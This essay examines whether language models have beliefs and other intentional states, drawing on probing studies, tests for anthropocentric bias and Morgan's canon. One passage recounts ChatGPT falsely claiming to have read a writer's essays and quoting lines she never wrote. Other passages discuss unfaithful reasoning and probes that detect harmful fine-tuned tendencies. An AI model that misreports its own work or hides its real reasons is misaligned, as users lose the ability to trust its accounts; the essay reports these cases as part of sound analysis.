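Board games are much simpler than the world that ordinary text describes. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of place and time in the Llama-2 language models. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the models' activations. The same representations covered different kinds of places, such as cities and landmarks, and did not depend much on the wording of the prompt. Some individual neurons also tracked location or time. These findings alone show only that the activations carry the information. When Yida Chen and colleagues pushed a city's represented location away from the truth, models got worse at naming its country, which is some evidence that the models use the information.

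Manhattan's street map is known exactly, so researchers can check in detail whether a network has learned it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. Their most accurate network produced legal turns 99% of the time. But when they tried to reconstruct a street map from its routes, the result included streets that ran east but were labelled "north-west", and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Random errors could not explain this, because a map reconstructed from real routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the truth. The researchers concluded that the network's map of the city was incoherent.

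Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network and reached a different conclusion. From the activations, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They then changed the represented position to an intersection one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections. The network also seems to represent the streets. When the researchers activated the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection usually grew the most.

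The routes looked strange because the network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. When a taxi on a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training, the pattern for its true position becomes weaker, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. This often causes no error, because the patterns that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns. When the legal turns differ, the network may choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's true position.

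In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the researchers found a wrong intersection of this kind. Removing its pattern reduced the probability that the network gave to illegal turns by about 55%. When they strengthened the correct position throughout each ride, the share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These experiments applied the test for misrepresentation to a real network, and found that an incorrect state accompanied some of the mistakes and that correcting it prevented many of them. Because the routes and the map always agreed in training, as with board games, the results can't show whether the states are about Manhattan or only about the abstract network of intersections that the routes define.

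The disagreement between the two studies matters for interpretationism. The best interpretation of the network's routes alone seemed to be that it had no coherent map. An interpretationist could reply that its behaviour on ordinary rides was always good evidence that it had one. Even so, looking inside the network explained its failures much better than attributing a bizarre map of Manhattan to it did.

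Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate state that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. One could compare the two states to a belief about where the taxi is and a desire to go somewhere. But they affect only the next turn, so they lack most of the connections that human beliefs and desires have.

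### Tracing the steps in a commercial model

The taxi network and Othello-GPT each perform a single task. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues published methods for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose chatbot, turns a particular prompt into an answer. In their diagrams, each node is an internal feature, and each link shows how strongly one feature contributes to another.

Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the main findings from research on a language model. When the model writes a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyming words become active before it writes the line that will end with one of them. The model can also answer a question by combining facts it stores separately, much as a person might work out which river runs through the French capital by first thinking of Paris. A concept activates the same features in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts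 of the network handle the final translation.

The poetry result is good evidence that some states are about something that hasn't happened yet, but that something is only a word. The multilingual result bears more directly on whether the model represents anything beyond text. A feature that responds to the same concept in three languages can't be about one particular word, but it could still be about a set of words with the same meaning. The result therefore doesn't rule out the view that models represent only language.

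A probe can find only the feature that researchers trained it to find, but a *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into a large set of features without anyone naming them in advance. Only a few of these features are active at once. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this method produced thousands of features that researchers could interpret, including some for particular people or places, errors in computer code, and deception. Researchers still have to decide what each feature stands for, usually by looking at what activates it, so they again face the problem of choosing between "subject" and "nearest noun".

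### Four conditions for belief

A state that represents a disc or an intersection is not necessarily a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet more or less fully.

| Condition | What it requires | A way to test it |
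|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Compare it with settled facts |
| Coherence | The state fits together across rephrased, negated and combined sentences | Check that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | Train a probe on sentences about cities and test it on sentences about plants |
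| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain |

Early studies show why accuracy isn't enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones very accurately. But their data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that usually went with truth in the original data, such as being the kind of sentence people often write.

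Coherence isn't enough to identify truth either. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding a state that gave consistent answers to a statement and its negation, but it also proved fragile. Many properties other than truth meet this test. For instance, if most people in some country believe that a bridge is safe, they presumably don't also believe that it is unsafe, so a state that tracked their opinion would be consistent too.

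In 2023 Samuel Marks and Tegmark paid more attention to negated and combined sentences. They also changed states that seemed to mark a statement as true so that they marked it as false, and measured the effect on the model's answers. This is the right kind of test of whether the model uses these states. But they found that the direction in the activations separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities, which is some evidence against a uniform representation of truth.

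Uniformity seems to matter less than the other conditions for whether a model has beliefs. A human brain might store beliefs about faces quite differently from beliefs about numbers, and both would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity mainly because researchers need it to identify a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer.

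The model must also use the state, and a state can meet the other conditions without meeting this one. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can form a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it. A person can also know something and not think of it at the right moment, but a state that never affected what the model did would hardly count as a belief.

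The accuracy condition makes it difficult to distinguish what a model believes from what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people control a model's evidence and so could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs. Researchers could use that control to train a model on many documents that falsely report that a certain bridge has closed. If the model had merely learned to repeat the claim, it would do so when asked but might still plan a route across the bridge. If it had acquired a false belief, the same internal state should affect its answer, its route and its estimate of the traffic on nearby bridges, and reversing that state should change all three.

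### How confident is a model?

Researchers can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering bets, but as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, a language model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. In 2025 Keeling and Street examined three other ways of measuring a model's confidence and, according to Millière and Buckner, found all of them unreliable.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Since its replies are partly random, the answer might be 90% one time and 70% another.

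Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. The result depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers and rescales them so that they add up to 1. "Canberra" then has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always answers "Canberra". The network's calculations are the same at every temperature, so these percentages can't all be its confidence that Canberra is the capital.

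The last method uses the output probabilities directly, but these are probabilities of tokens, whereas confidence concerns what a sentence means. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "The" a probability of 0.3. A response starting with "The" may continue as "The capital is Canberra", so 0.5 may understate how likely the model is to answer Canberra. Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording would be very difficult, and the total would still measure how likely the model is to give that answer, which may differ from its confidence that the answer is true.

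All three methods rely on what the model writes, so measuring its internal states might avoid some of their problems. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. Someone who knew the process could calculate, after each symbol, how probable each hidden state was. The researchers found these probabilities laid out geometrically in the networks' activations, even when they formed a fractal.

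This shows that networks of the same general kind as language models can encode degrees of probability internally. The researchers could recognise the pattern because they had designed the process and knew the correct probabilities. Nobody knows how confident a language model should be that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so it is much harder to tell whether a state inside the model measures its confidence.

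### From concepts to attitudes

In 2025 David Chalmers proposed *propositional interpretability*, a programme for describing what happens inside AI systems in terms of attitudes to whole propositions, such as the belief that a bridge is dangerous. Finding one feature for a bridge and another for danger doesn't show that a model has that belief. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers looks for "generalized propositional attitudes", which may lack some features of human beliefs and desires. Researchers could therefore make progress without first settling whether models have minds like ours.

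Such a programme has to find out how a model combines concepts. If a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model has to represent who lives where as well as the people and the cities, because the features for all four would be equally active if Ann lived in Rome and Bob in Paris. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models can keep track of such pairings by attaching matching vectors to a thing and its attributes, like putting the same coloured sticker on a suitcase and its owner's ticket.

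Researchers also have to identify the attitude. A state with the content that a bridge is dangerous might record what the model takes to be true, what a character in a story thinks, or what the user wrongly believes. These would have different effects. If the state records what a character thinks, strengthening it should change what the character does in the story, but not the model's advice to someone about to cross the bridge. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions help identify beliefs, but researchers would need other conditions for desires and intentions, which must affect what a system tries to bring about.

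### Can we ask the model?

A model's answers about what it believes may be unreliable, and so may the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. According to Millière and Buckner, whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Models have sometimes even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. This matters because, in Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that interviews people for jobs could reject a candidate because of race or gender and then give completely different reasons.

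*Activation oracles*, a more recent alternative, are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2026 paper by Karvonen and colleagues in which oracles handled material very different from their training data and could uncover harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had introduced into a model. Oracles are more flexible than probes because researchers don't have to train a new one for each question. But an oracle is itself a language model, so it might give a plausible answer that the activations don't support. As with a probe, researchers have to check the answer by changing the state it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

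Oracles and probes could also help test whether models have anything like first-person authority. A model that says it is unsure about a bridge may have no special access to its own states, since anyone who read the same conversation might guess that it was unsure. Researchers could have a second model make that guess, then compare both answers with the first model's internal states. If the first model's reports were consistently more accurate than the second model's guesses, and changed when researchers changed the states being reported, the reports would probably depend on those states and not only on what people usually say in such conversations.

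## Is reluctance to attribute such states justified or biased?

Someone could accept every result about Othello-GPT and the taxi network and still refuse to say that any machine has intentional states. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists were similarly reluctant to attribute such states to animals. Critics call this reluctance a human-centred bias, while its defenders call it scientific caution. We need a test for bias to judge who is right, but we don't first have to settle whether animals or machines have intentional states.

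### When is a standard biased?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call a pattern of reasoning biased if it lacks adequate justification. Reluctance to attribute intentional states can be biased in this sense if people hold non-humans to a standard they don't apply to humans, when no relevant difference justifies it. It can also be biased if people demand a feature that human minds happen to have but that the state in question doesn't need.

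Suppose a teacher decides that a chatbot has no beliefs about a battle because it gave two different dates for it, but decides that a student who does the same is merely confused. She is using a double standard, unless she has other evidence about the student that she lacks about the chatbot.

Demands for unnecessary features are harder to identify than double standards, which we can often find by checking how we treat people. To tell whether a state requires a feature, we need a theory of that state. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the discomfort people tend to feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without feelings has no beliefs, but if it only accompanies belief in humans, demanding it of a machine is biased.

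A biased judgment can still be correct. Someone who denies that machines have beliefs merely because he dislikes computers may be right that they have none. Showing that he is biased discredits his reason for the denial, but it gives us no reason to think that machines have beliefs.

### Morgan's canon

In the 1890s, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now the best-known rule of caution about animal minds. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) states the rule roughly as follows: we should not explain an organism's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him lift it by accident at first and then gradually get quicker, so trial and error was enough to explain the trick, though a visitor might have thought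 that Tony understood latches.

Morgan had evidence for the simpler explanation of Tony's behaviour. His canon is more controversial when the evidence fits both explanations equally well. Elliott Sober pointed out that we can make two mistakes about an animal, crediting it with a faculty it lacks or denying it one it has. The canon protects us only from the first, and he saw no general reason to think that mistake worse. In a remark that Millière and Rathkopf quote, he said that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". He also argued that simplicity can favour the higher faculty. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that both inherited one mechanism than that each species has its own.

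Simon Fitzpatrick attacked the canon in 2008 and again in *Against Morgan's Canon* (2017). He proposed accepting an explanation, whether it appeals to a higher or a lower faculty, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Suppose an ape's gaze could be explained either by an understanding of false beliefs or by a rule about where people search. Under the canon, we should accept the rule. Fitzpatrick would leave the question open until an experiment separates the two explanations.

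His advice seems a better guide to what to believe. The canon is still useful as a research habit, because scientists who follow it look for simple explanations and design experiments that could rule them out, as Clayton and Dickinson did with their jays. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, adds that people have often misread Morgan as condemning any appeal to mental states where a behaviourist explanation is available. Most philosophers have thought Morgan's own argument for the canon fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober now defend it.

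Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a language model, because Morgan based "higher" and "lower" on comparisons between animals. Memorising a million answers takes less intelligence than finding a general method, but it may take far more storage, so it isn't obvious whether memorisation or a general method is the more modest explanation.

### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of anthropomorphism had led scientists into the opposite mistake. He called it *anthropodenial*, which means ruling out in advance human characteristics that animals may have. He complained, for example, that some scientists wrote about vocalised panting rather than say that a tickled ape laughs. De Waal argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, their mental processes are probably similar too.

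Like Stich's comparison of a dog with a man going to the fridge, this argument depends on shared ancestry, so it doesn't apply to language models. Also, denying that an animal has a mental state is not always anthropodenial. A researcher who tests monkeys for an understanding of false beliefs and reports finding none has not ruled it out in advance.

In 2013 Cameron Buckner described a related mistake, *anthropofabulation*, in which people define a mental capacity in terms of what humans do and also exaggerate how well humans do it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of requiring a network to make almost no grammatical errors before crediting it with human-like competence, while overlooking the errors people make. Linguists usually excuse people's errors as slips by speakers who know the rules. If that is reasonable, some of a model's errors may be slips too,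 and if it isn't, people's errors should also count against them.

Unequal test conditions can make humans look better than they are. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, who tested verb agreement in sentences with nested clauses. People did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

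### Hidden competence and unfamiliar mechanisms

Psychologists distinguish what someone is able to do from what they do on a particular occasion. A student may fail an exam through nerves despite knowing the material, or pass it by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost exclusively to explain away good results. They describe two biases that follow from treating models differently from people.

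They call one *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, for instance, compared two ways of testing grammar. One asked a model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second, since answering the question requires a model to judge sentences as well as keep track of grammar. Similarly, an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognise itself but not care about the mark.

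Excuses of this kind can be hard to assess. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (MNQ). The models did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. That may be right, but a defender could find some obstacle to blame for almost any failure. Such an excuse is convincing only if removing the obstacle helps. If counting was the problem, models should do better on the shuffled puzzles when they can use a program to count.

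Sometimes researchers can remove the obstacle without changing anything else. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights stayed the same, so the early mistake didn't show that it hadn't learned what it needed.

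Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a system lacks a competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. A network that learned a general way of adding numbers that no human uses would still be able to add, whereas one that had only memorised a list of sums would not. On this view, we shouldn't dismiss Othello-GPT's representation of the board merely because it depends on many small rules that a human player wouldn't use, but it would be fair to object that those rules fail in some positions.

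*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) points out that researchers who study animals already look for cognition in bees and octopuses, and even in plants and slime moulds, which makes sense only if very different structures could produce it.

But it isn't always chauvinistic to care about the mechanism. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses people with aphantasia, perhaps 4% of the population, who report having little or no mental imagery. Many of them do well at tasks that others solve by mentally rotating an object. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have a different kind of it, so our concept of mental imagery seems to require a certain mechanism, even in people. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that belief and desire depend much less on mechanism than pain or imagery does. That seems right, since people confidently attributed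 beliefs to one another long before they knew what brains do. The Blockhead case suggests that mechanism may matter to some extent, but the problem with Blockhead is that it works nothing out, not that it differs from us.

### Are theories of content human-centred?

Theories of content could also be biased, because philosophers developed most of them by thinking about humans. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that content depends largely on a system's surroundings and history, but argue that existing theories of this kind include details that matter only for creatures like us.

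Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that decides whether a woman called Lucie is too risky to lend to. Kripke's theory requires someone to have first attached a word to a thing, perhaps by pointing, and later speakers to intend to use the word as others have. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended anything, so the theory, applied strictly, implies that the network's output isn't about Lucie's credit risk.

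Cappelen and Dever propose to abstract from the human details. They think pointing matters because it anchors a word to something, and that training could do the same. Programmers trained SmartCredit on old cases that they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and this anchored its output to the property of being high risk. Cappelen and Dever warn that a theory can become too abstract. If it required only some relation to the environment, we would learn almost nothing from it, so they look for a "sweet spot" between that extreme and the human details.

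It is hard to know where that spot is. Suppose a technician puts labelled weights on a kitchen scale and turns a screw until the dial agrees with the labels. This is a lot like training SmartCredit, but few people would say the scale has intentional states. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the scale's reading is at least about weight, in the way a sentence on paper is about something. But then their method may give SmartCredit only derived intentionality.

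Cappelen and Dever's way of choosing between versions of the theory makes this worry more serious. Suppose SmartCredit makes wild errors about people who speculate in bitcoin. One version might imply that its output means "high risk", and another that it means "bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk". Cappelen and Dever recommend the version that gives the people who use SmartCredit the most knowledge. Which version that is could depend on how many speculators apply for loans and whether the bank lends to them. If the bank changed its policy, the meaning of the output might change even though nothing inside SmartCredit had changed. The internal state of Dennett's vending machine changed meaning in the same way when the machine was moved to Panama.

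They also begin by assuming that a network detects high risk, and then ask what in its history could explain this. Starting this way is reasonable for human names, since nobody doubts that people refer to things. For a neural network, it assumes what sceptics deny. The method can therefore help us decide what a network's states are about only if we already have reason to think they are about something.

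Still, the charge of bias is partly right. A theory that requires pointing and conscious intentions only because humans have them would fail the test. But some theories of content were never that narrow. Millikan developed her theory with beavers and bees in mind as well as people, and many teleosemanticists allow that learning can create functions.

### The case for caution

People attribute minds very readily. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a short film of triangles and a circle moving about described a chase with frightened characters trying to escape. Some psychologists think this readiness evolved because mistaking a predator for a windblown bush may be fatal, whereas the opposite mistake does little harm. Many users of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, felt that it understood them, although it imitated a psychotherapist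 mainly by turning their statements back into questions.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) describe the tendency to see models as human-like as automatic and unconscious, even in people with advanced technical knowledge. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They also think these terms reflect assumptions that limit research, such as that models should reason in ordinary language or take tests written for people. Treating models as human-like can therefore lead researchers to judge them by human standards.

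Survey estimates of how many people consider chatbots conscious vary widely. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports that about two-thirds of participants in one study gave a probability above zero that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. In another survey, of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious or sentient. But in a nationally representative survey that Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) cite in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, only 10% of Americans thought that ChatGPT was sentient. The wording explains some of the difference, since a person can give a probability of 1% without believing that a chatbot is conscious.

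Ladak and colleagues also asked 975 Americans to rate the mental capacities of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock and an ant, from 0 to 100. The AI systems' average ratings for feeling pleasure and pain ranged from 5 to 17, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Their ratings for making plans and controlling themselves ranged from 22 to 39, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. Participants were therefore more willing to credit machines with something like goals than with feelings.

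These surveys are mostly about consciousness, so they are only indirect evidence of how many people attribute beliefs to chatbots. The way people talk about chatbots can also be misleading, since someone who says that a chatbot is sulking may mean it no more seriously than when they talk about a character in a film. The surveys do show that a substantial minority take such attributions seriously, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

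A stronger reason for caution is that language models learned to write from people who have beliefs, hopes and fears. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 people who are worried about a bridge say so when asked, as do 5 of every 100 who aren't. If a person says "I'm worried about the bridge", that is good evidence of worry, because worried people are 18 times as likely to say it. Now suppose that a chatbot would write the same sentence in 90 of 100 such conversations whether or not it was worried. Its statement would be no evidence of worry. Real cases probably fall between these two, but learning from human text makes it easier to produce the words without the state.

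In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* recounts how ChatGPT praised her work and, when she became suspicious, assured her that it had read every word. It then quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Its replies were what an enthusiastic reader might have written, but they were not evidence that it had read anything.

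This argument is much weaker for behaviour that isn't already in human text. If someone tells a chatbot that a bridge closed this morning, and the chatbot plans a new route, changes the arrival time and warns a second driver, it can't have copied all of this from its training data. It learned from human text how people plan routes, but something in the system still has to keep track of the closed bridge.

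Companies also design chatbots to seem human. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such systems "anthropomimetic", meaning they imitate people. These chatbots refer to themselves as "I" and use emotional language, and some companion apps try to build a relationship with the user. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was not much more advanced than earlier ones, but its developers had fine-tuned it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use. When designers add a human-like feature because people respond to it, the feature is no longer a good sign of a mind. Nobody designed animals such as toads to appeal to people, though dogs may be a partial exception because people have bred them for traits they like.

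Grzankowski and colleagues think we should start by attributing some mental states to chatbots and stop if we find a good reason to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen pal we have never met. We would naturally assume that the pen pal had a mind, and Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to drop this assumption just because we learned that the pen pal was a machine. He is right that being a machine isn't enough of a reason. But if we also learned that the pen pal had been trained to imitate billions of pages of human text, and that a company had adjusted its style to please us, we would have a reason to reconsider whether the letters were evidence of a mind.

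This kind of caution passes the test for bias, because we also apply it to people. We treat an actor's tears as weak evidence of grief, and an interviewer gives less weight to answers that a candidate has rehearsed with a coach. The caution justifies asking for evidence that imitation and design can't easily explain, such as the results of changing a chatbot's internal states. It doesn't justify concluding that the chatbot has no intentional states.

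### Five reasons for refusing

People who deny that language models have intentional states give several reasons, and some are much better than others.

| Reason | What it mainly rests on | Do we apply the same standard to people? |
|---|---|---|
| "It only predicts words" | A double standard | No, since we don't say that people's neurons "only fire" |
| It has no senses or body | A disputed theory | Hard to tell, since nobody lacks every sense and a body |
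| It isn't alive | A disputed theory | Yes, and people meet it |
| It has no evolutionary history | A disputed theory | Only if we also discount what people learn |
| It fails easy tasks | Evidence | Only if we count people's failures too |

Saying that a language model only predicts words doesn't show that it has no beliefs, just as a complete description of a brain in terms of firing neurons wouldn't show that its owner has none. The two descriptions may be about the same thing at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system does, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry them out. For example, people monitor temperature by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and nerves carry those signals to the brain. These descriptions are compatible, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that psychological descriptions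 can be compatible with them too. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next word can require reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it helps to be able to draw the conclusion.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who call models "just" next-token predictors often don't say which essential ability the models lack. The argument is stronger when they do. For instance, someone might claim that training on prediction selects only for states about words. That claim doesn't apply a double standard, but it depends on a disputed theory of content.

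In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) often answer claims that language models lack something essential, such as senses or a body, by pointing to the variety of human abilities. Blind people and completely paralysed people have beliefs, so neither sight nor movement is necessary. But a blind person can still hear and touch, and someone who is now paralysed has usually had years of using a body. These comparisons show that no particular sense is essential, but they don't show that a system could do without all of them. Requiring some contact with the world for intentional states therefore relies on a theory of how content arises, and needn't reflect prejudice.

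One reason for denying that machines have intentional states is that they aren't alive. This standard treats people, toads and bacteria alike, so it isn't a double standard, and "human-centred" describes it poorly. It would still be biased if content doesn't require life, and nobody has yet shown that it does. The same is true of Searle's appeal to the causal powers of the brain. Millière and Rathkopf warn that if we define a capacity as requiring a particular physical make-up, no experiment could ever show that a computer has that capacity. That is a good reason not to settle the matter by definition, but someone with an argument that belief depends on living matter could still be right.

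A teleosemanticist who denies that machines have intentional states because they have no evolutionary history may be consistent, since many teleosemanticists also deny that Swampman has beliefs. But it would be a double standard to accept that human learning can give states content and reject training merely because it happens in a machine. Cojocariu's appeal to a child's direct contact with things is not a double standard of this kind, whether or not the argument succeeds.

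Failure at easy tasks can be real evidence against attributing intentional states to a system. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. The instability of models' answers, which worries Goldstein and Levinstein, is evidence of the same kind.

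A single strange mistake shows much less. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never receive the separate letters. In that case, the mistake has more to do with the model's input than with its reasoning. In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died.

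People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody infers that they have no beliefs about the Bible. They recognised a familiar question and answered too quickly, and the models may have done the same with the riddle. We can check by pointing out the change and asking again. Someone who knows the story will usually correct "Moses" at once. If a model also corrects itself, and then handles other altered riddles, the original mistake is poor evidence against attributing beliefs to it. If it keeps giving the old answer however clearly we explain the change, the failure should count against it, as it would for a person.
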